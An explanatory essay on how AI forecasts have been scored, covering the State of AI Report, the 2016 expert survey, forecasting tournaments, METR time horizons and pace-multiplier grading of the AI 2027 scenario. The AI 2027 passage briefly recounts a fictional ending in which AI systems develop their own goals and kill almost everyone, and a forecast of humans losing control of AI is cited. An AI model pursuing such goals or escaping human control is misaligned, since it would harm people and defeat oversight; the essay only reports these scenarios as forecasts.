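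### What a hit rate leaves out

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and publicly grades the previous year's. By its 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its authors never edit a prediction after publication and give a reason for each verdict, which makes their record more open than most forecasters'.

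We still can't tell how well the forecasters predicted, because they gave no probabilities. They were very well calibrated if they thought each prediction had about an even chance, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure of each, which would give them a Brier score of 0.43 when partial hits count as misses.

The hit rate also depends heavily on how partial hits are scored. Of the ten predictions from 2025, the authors graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The hit rate for that year is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count as half a hit and 70% if they count as full hits.

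A hit rate also gives every prediction the same weight. In 2023, the State of AI Report predicted that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, and that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or an equivalent on Spotify. It counts both predictions as hits. Suppose a well-informed outsider would have given the first a 90% chance and the second 10%. A forecaster who was certain of both would beat the outsider's logarithmic penalty by the largest possible margin, which is only 0.1 for governance but 2.3 for the song.

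The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong standard for their record because most of their predictions are of unlikely events, and that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". This is a reasonable defence, and 48% would be impressive if outsiders had given these events a 20% chance on average. But nobody asked outsiders at the time, and hindsight bias would affect any estimate made now.

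### Scoring the 2016 survey

The AI Impacts survey does include probabilities. In 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered questions about when AI would reach milestones, including 32 narrow tasks such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning the World Series of Poker. Each researcher saw four of the tasks. Some gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the chance of success within ten, twenty and fifty years.

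Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the median answers to the survey's first version against what had been achieved by February 2023. Respondents had estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. Because it wasn't possible to check what labs might have done, Levermore counted a task only if someone had publicly done it. To allow for the year a lab might need, Levermore compared what had been done after six and a half years with what the researchers expected to be feasible after five and a half.

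Forecasts about tasks that nobody seriously attempted score badly under this reading. The researchers were 90% sure that AI would be able to beat the best humans at Angry Birds within six years, but it hadn't done so, probably because no major lab had seriously tried.

Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to fifteen. The researchers had expected about nine. To get a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. For example, the researchers gave AI an even chance of handling telephone banking within six years, but because only five and a half years had passed, Levermore treated this as a 10% forecast.

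| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The resulting Brier score is 0.21. It splits into a calibration error of 0.018, discrimination of 0.021 and base-rate uncertainty of 0.215. Nearly all the calibration error comes from the 24 tasks in the bottom group, many of which the researchers had given more than a 10% chance.

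Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference to their overall score. Drawing straight lines between the three dates for each task and reading off the chance at five and a half years raises the expected number of achievements from 6.8 to 9.2, but makes the Brier score very slightly worse, at 0.216. The researchers score better on tasks such as writing Python code, but much worse on Angry Birds, where their forecast rises from 50% to 80%.

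The post first gave the Brier score as 0.19. The essayist Scott Alexander, who was grading the same survey, questioned several of Levermore's verdicts, and Levermore changed two of them on 3 March, according to the forum version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. The new verdicts were that AI had not beaten the best players at the video game StarCraft II, and that it could explain its moves in any computer game it played well. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The rise from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore came entirely from the verdict on explaining moves. Levermore's evidence for that verdict included a clear account ChatGPT had given of an imagined game.

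Both versions of the post also estimate how the researchers would have done if they had expected everything to happen later or sooner. Some figures differ between a post's summary and its main text, so the table gives both.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score, first version | Brier score, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Every task 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every task 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
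| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every task 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every task 1.5 times sooner | 0.27 or 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled between tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the researchers had been about right on the overall speed of AI, and that the result should slightly raise trust in their other forecasts. The direction seems right, though the gaps between the scores may be too large. Applying the rounding rule directly to the revised results gives 0.24 for the version 1.5 times later and 0.25 for the version 1.5 times sooner.

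The shuffled version tests whether the researchers knew which tasks AI would manage first, but Levermore shuffled only once, and that shuffle seems to have been an unlucky one. The average score over all possible shuffles of the rounded probabilities is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did. They probably had some idea of which tasks were easier, but 32 tasks are too few to be confident.

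### Comparison forecasts

In the forum discussion, one reader thought a score of 0.21 was only slightly better than random guessing, which the reader put at 0.25. Levermore replied that random guessing would do much worse. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, but picking 10%, 50% or 90% at random for each task gives 0.36 on average, and choosing between 0% and 100% by coin flip gives an average of 0.5.

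None of these is a demanding comparison. A better one is a constant forecast, made by someone who expects nine of the 32 tasks to be done but has no idea which, and so gives every task 28%. That forecast would score about 0.216. The researchers' 0.2125 is better by less than 0.004, and the original version of the score is better by 0.028. Alexander also argued that AI could already write a good high-school history essay. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had reached that standard, but didn't change the verdict because the chatbot had come out too late. Counting the essay as done would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.24 and the constant forecast's to 0.23, so the constant forecast would have scored better.

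The 28% does come from the researchers' own good estimate of the total. Someone who had given every task 10% would have scored 0.26. The survey is therefore decent evidence that machine-learning researchers in 2016 had a sensible view of the overall pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first.

Even the good estimate of the pace may have been partly luck. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also found the 2016 forecasts impressive, with six milestones arriving sooner than the median forecast and six later. But in the summer of 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers, and nine milestones arrived sooner than expected and none later. The new group didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had met that standard in 2019. ChatGPT came out about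 three months after the survey and, by Alexander's count, met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later. It should have moved six years if he is right, and not at all if the researchers had fixed dates in mind.

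For quantities that change over time, such as benchmark scores, the usual comparison forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues". These are harder to beat than they sound, and in the 2022 tournament simple algorithms beat individual forecasters. How well "no change" does also depends on the starting score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people to forecast several benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real problems in Python software, the best score was 55% when they made their forecasts. Their median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. They missed by 7 points, while "no change" would have missed by 26. But OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best score to 71.7%, and a "no change" forecast made after that would have missed by only 9 points. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning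 problems, o3 hardly changed the starting score of 0.60. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, so the forecasters clearly beat "no change".

Trend forecasts depend on which trend the forecaster chooses and how far back it goes. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that these figures projected progress that was too slow, although he was more optimistic about AI than most people. A grader who picks the trend line afterwards can make the same forecaster look bold or timid, so it's best to write down the comparison forecast when the original forecast is made.

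Comparison forecasts also help a little to account for question difficulty. Alexander cites data that Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The comparison forecasts came from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that happened k times in n tries a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of happening on the next try. An event that occurred in two of the last eight years would get 30%. Metaculus beat this rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. The smaller margin could mean that AI is harder to forecast, that the site's AI questions are harder, or that Metaculus users know less about AI. Telling whether forecasters did well because they were skilled or because their questions were easy requires having different people forecast the same questions.

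### Forecasts that are still open

Many predictions about AI give a date or a range of dates, and people want to judge them before the last date arrives. The best way is to compare how much probability each forecaster assigned to what has happened so far. Suppose A gave a 50% chance that AI would run a company unaided by the end of 2026, B gave 15%, and the year ends without it happening. A had assigned this outcome 50% and B had assigned it 85%, so the evidence favours B by 1.7 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put about 63% on B's view.

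A later success can reverse the result, as with McLau's Millennium Prize forecast. If A had also put 25% on 2027 at the outset and B had put 10%, and an AI runs a company that year, the evidence over the whole period favours A by 2.5 to 1.

A forecast is harder to score before its deadline if the forecaster gave only one probability. Scoring only the questions that have already resolved is misleading, because a question can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Halfway through a year, all the resolved questions with year-end deadlines will be ones where AI succeeded, so anyone who gave low probabilities will look too pessimistic about AI progress.

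It is also unfair to score forecasts for a year as if the year had already ended. Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026, five at 80% and five at 20%, still had over four months to run when she scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). If the chance of success was spread evenly over the year, an 80% forecast implies about a 63% chance by 13 August, and a 20% forecast about 13%. She should have expected 3.8 of the ten tasks by that date, rather than the five she expected by December. AI is therefore ahead of her schedule on the lenient count of five, but behind it on the strict count of two. If AI speeds up during the year, the expected number by August is below 3.8. For predictions that lay out a sequence of events, graders can instead estimate a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed.

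Assuming the same steady chance each year makes it possible to score the other half of the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave probabilities for ten years ahead. One of Levermore's readers suggested this and guessed that these forecasts would do worse. With Levermore's revised verdicts, they score 0.20, slightly better than the 0.21 for the half already scored and also better than the constant forecast. This result depends on the steady-chance assumption, which the reader admitted wasn't very realistic for AI.

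### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts assigned researchers to the two halves of the survey at random, so their forecasts should have agreed, but often they didn't. Researchers who gave years put a 50% chance on AI writing a good history essay within seven years, while those who gave probabilities put only a 25% chance on it within ten. The first group also put a 50% chance on AI being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years, while the second group put only a 30% chance on it.

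AI Impacts reported that asking for probabilities rather than years consistently produced later forecasts. Levermore checked ten of the narrow tasks and found a weaker pattern, with five forecasts later, three the same and two earlier. But the effect persisted in later surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers in 2023 who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away.

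Such a large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and worked out an answer on the spot. Grace and colleagues take it as a sign that even the combined answer to a question may not be an accurate guide. The gap also means that a score depends partly on how the question was worded, so a group that did well when asked for years may not do as well when asked for probabilities.

The survey's ten-year forecasts reached their deadline in 2026, but nobody appears to have published a score for them yet. They would make a better test than Levermore's, because a grader could use the stated probabilities without rounding or spreading them. The two wordings also produced clearly different predictions. The researchers who gave probabilities expected about 13 of the 32 tasks within ten years, while the answers of those who gave years imply about 18.

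Two mathematics tasks could make the score of the researchers who gave probabilities much worse. They gave a 5% chance to AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, and the same chance to AI routinely devising and proving theorems fit for top journals. If a grader counts both as feasible by 2026, each will have a Brier penalty of 0.90, and together they will add 0.056 to the average over all 32 tasks.

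## How surveys and tournaments have forecast AI progress

Since 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI 2025 survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have each asked well over a hundred people for numerical forecasts about AI. Because they asked different people different questions, comparing the errors in their forecasts is a way to check whether forecasters tend to get AI wrong in one direction.

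### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by the institute's 2025 accuracy report.

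Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The table shows how much probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
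| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave every result at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. The experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. Two of the tournament's climate questions fit the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, where the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, where the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but fast progress happened only in AI. Two climate questions aren't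 enough to show that specialists are generally too hopeful about their own technology, but they are a reason not to attribute the AI experts' better forecasts entirely to insight.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

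Individual participants still failed to beat two simple algorithms, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that the algorithms were good at forecasting AI, and "no change" would have failed badly on all four of the tests above.

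Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it didn't beat a forecast that extended the trend. A median cancels out errors in different directions, so it couldn't help much on the AI tests, where most people were wrong in the same direction.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

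### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, invited people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and AI Digest (2025) counted 421 respondents after filtering the data. Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Quantity | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
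|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
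| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They predicted about half the companies' actual revenue and three times as much public concern as pollsters found.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. That score was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after it, so the median of 40% comes mostly from people who had just seen a large part of the year's progress.

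Some of the errors came from the starting figures. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI also blames respondents for not extrapolating the trend and for assuming that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

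The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, because the OpenAI part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains a little under half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest is because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold.

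AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so that question can't be scored. In spring 2025 AI Digest had expected to discard the CBRN question as well, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. These three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, but the score improves to 0.14 if the CBRN question is left out.

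Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She had registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement, and Planned Obsolescence reports that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also somewhat overestimated public concern. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion by multiplying the starting figure she was given. If the correct starting figure was $6.4 billion, as a friend told her, she thinks her forecast was only somewhat too low.

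Cotra overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated how useful AI would be in practice. She points out that people usually say forecasters make the opposite mistakes.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take part in a second round, which closed in January 2026 and resolves at the end of the year. It also considers whether the first round's results support respondents' median date of 2030 for machines that surpass people at every cognitive task. Respondents had been about right on benchmarks, but those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The two groups can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about how much benchmarks matter, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't show which group is right about 2030.

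### Time horizons in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published numerical forecasts for the end of the year along with the ten task predictions. The time horizon in the table is for a 50% success rate on software tasks, as measured by METR. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Cotra now works there.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
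| Epoch AI's index of 37 benchmarks | 154 | 169 | None given |
| Revenue of the same three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | 4.4 points | 4 points | −10 to 8 points |

Cotra described her revenue forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but the $110 billion she forecast is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. Anyone scoring the forecast should use $110 billion, but an arithmetic slip could explain part of a large miss.

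She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some group of AI systems.

Cotra's time-horizon forecast came from a simple extrapolation. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by December 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that she thought 24 hours was already much too low, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year,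 if METR could measure it.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best model would reach about 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January range includes that figure, but her revised guess is about three times as high.

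The comparison is a little unfair to the revised guess, which was about tasks like METR's old ones. Twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 75 hours by late November. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks give lower figures. If the new tasks are the reason, Cotra may have been right in February about how fast the models were improving, and her original forecast would score well partly because METR changed its tasks. She had expected METR to need new tasks to measure 24 hours, but said she wasn't thinking too hard about how they would differ.

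The measurements are also rough. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Forecasts of the doubling time are therefore safer to score than forecasts of a particular time horizon.

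The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, made a similar forecast a few months after Cotra. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel since June 2025, usually monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute chose the kinds of experts policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. These percentiles show that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

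Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, a stricter measure than Cotra's. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was close to the expert forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

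Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. The median expert seems to have assumed that this older, slower trend would continue from a figure that was about to jump. The experts' longer-range forecast was slower still, with an even chance of AI reaching eight hours by 2030, though doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours would have reached that by autumn 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028.

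### A Millennium Prize problem

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median expert put the chance by 2040 at 60%. A quarter of the experts put it below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, far earlier than most of these forecasts, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait after publication applies to the 2030 question too. The institute took seven years after publication to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved before AI. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the institute could accept it in 2029, but another seven-year delay would push acceptance to 2034. The 2030 question could therefore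 resolve "no", as the 2027 one almost certainly will.

The 2040 question is a better test of what people thought AI could do, because it leaves the Clay Institute plenty of time. If it resolves "yes", as now seems very likely, the median expert will have a Brier score of 0.16. Everyone in the most sceptical quarter will score worse than 0.49, and everyone in the most confident quarter will score better than 0.04. But forecasts for 2040 reveal little about when people expected the first solution. An expert who gave 85% might have expected it in 2038.

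Whether the Riemann proof counts can also depend on a question's wording. The panel's question allows human help, as long as five expert mathematicians would agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably essential. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the Riemann proof may not qualify. The site's median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030, but only seventeen people had forecast.

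### Which way to correct

Raising every forecast about AI, as a forecaster might have decided to do after the 2022 tournament, would have been a poor rule for the AI 2025 survey. Raising each median in the table by a fifth, with percentages capped at 100%, would have improved the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue but made the other four worse. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have missed by 19 points instead of 7, and the nearly exact forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench would have been too high.

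A subtler rule is that AI becomes impressive as fast as optimists expect, but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. It is a big exception, because revenue is one of the more direct signs that people find AI useful. Even respondents who were unusually optimistic about AI forecast only half the actual revenue, while their forecast for public concern was too high. Someone who treated both as "real-world effects" and adjusted the two forecasts in the same direction would have made one of them worse.

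Checking that the starting figures were current would have been more useful. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey had outdated figures for Cybench and revenue, and the LEAP panel's figure for time horizons went out of date within three weeks. In all three cases, a newer figure would have brought the forecast closer to the result. Forecasters can make this check without knowing whether their forecasts will be too high or too low, but outdated figures don't explain why respondents overestimated public concern and the score on SWE-bench Verified.

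Some forecasters have already revised their broader views. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked the LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half. Nobody can check these answers until 2040, so we don't yet know whether the revisions made them more accurate.

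The institute has also had to correct how it described the panel's answers. It asked experts how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23%. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that 23% was the chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match of the three, not the chance that everything in it would happen. The institute agreed to fix the wording, which could have led someone grading the forecast in 2030 to judge it against the wrong event.

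### The alignment community's share

Of these groups, respondents to the AI 2025 survey most resembled the alignment community. AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter, social media and personal networks, and some probably came because they followed safety researchers who had shared their own forecasts. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes such views as fairly common in the AI safety community. But about a quarter of respondents had no professional or academic experience with AI, and four-fifths of the rest had five years or less. They also volunteered, so their median forecast may differ from that of the whole community.

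The results of a few well-known members are public. Besides Cotra's third place, the AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are strong results, but they cover only staff who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland, who also works there, stayed anonymous because he was deciding how to resolve and score the questions. The three did especially well by expecting faster progress on Cybench and a smaller increase in public concern than most people did. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified.

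The tournament and the LEAP panel provide less evidence about the alignment community. LEAP groups its experts by profession, so a safety researcher could be counted under computer science, industry or policy. The tournament did include people who were very worried about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared their forecasts with other people's. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts weren't unusual. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's views. Checking the short-range forecasts couldn't do much to settle the dispute either, because people who disagreed about extinction had made similar predictions about the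 next few years.

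## Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Surveys cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion in separate questions, so respondents don't have to explain how their answers fit together. A scenario combines such predictions into one dated story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario about AI. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027. Its AI systems then speed up AI research so much that by the end of the year they are far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and its AI systems turn out to be safe, partly through luck.

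Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they tried to get the main points right and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems in the story develop. Some of the details were bound to be wrong, so marking the whole story true or false would be pointless. The authors instead measure how fast real events are progressing compared with the story.

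### The pace multiplier

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the method. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and moves the remaining dates to match. The check produces a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted.

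The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, started at 72%, and AI 2027 predicted that it would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so the multiplier was about 0.19. By the end of the year, the best score had risen to 80.9%. That was about two-thirds of the predicted gain in more than twice the time, which makes the multiplier roughly 0.3. When a score rises in jumps, the multiplier can depend a good deal on the date of grading.

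When a quantity reaches the predicted level late, a grader can divide the predicted time by the actual time. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, which gives a multiplier of about 0.4.

The grader stretches the remaining timeline by dividing the scenario's waiting times by the multiplier. In *AI 2027*, the "takeoff" from automated programming to superintelligence takes up all of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, so at 75% of the predicted pace the takeoff would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. The table shows the same calculation for other multipliers.

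| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 66% | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

This assumes the multiplier stays the same, which is a strong assumption for a scenario in which progress keeps accelerating. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't rely on it entirely. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After using a separate model to adjust for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

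### The February and August gradings

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on how they combined the categories of prediction. When they combined the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged about 53%.

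They prefer the lower figures, because most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI system will be with a given amount of computing power. This is a good reason to give computing power less weight. But the choice between 58% and 84% moves the start of the takeoff by eleven months, so it would be better to set the weights when publishing a scenario than when grading it.

OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted revenue much less accurately. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate. As it predicted, AI agents that book trips and order food struggled to find regular users, while programming agents caught on quickly. The scenario clearly overestimated OpenBrain's lead, which it put at three to nine months. The authors estimate that the real leader was at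 most two months ahead.

By July the authors had raised their estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise came from new data, but the authors had also changed what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one about SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. They left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public models and for the companies' internal models.

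Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating where AI is now, since a score from mid-2025 is weak evidence about August 2026, but less sense for judging the forecasters, whose SWE-bench prediction is still a miss. A single multiplier can't measure both AI progress and forecasting skill, and readers who saw it rise from 65% to about 80% could easily have attributed the whole change to faster progress.

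### Why the number is fragile

The largest ambiguity in grading the scenario comes from a mistake in a graph. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors shared a graph of how they expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks to grow. An outside critic showed that the curve didn't match their model's typical output, and they agreed. Time horizons at an 80% success rate have grown at 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. The first figure implies that the takeoff begins in late 2027, and the second implies December 2026. Both are fair grades, the first for the forecast the public saw and the second for what the model implied.

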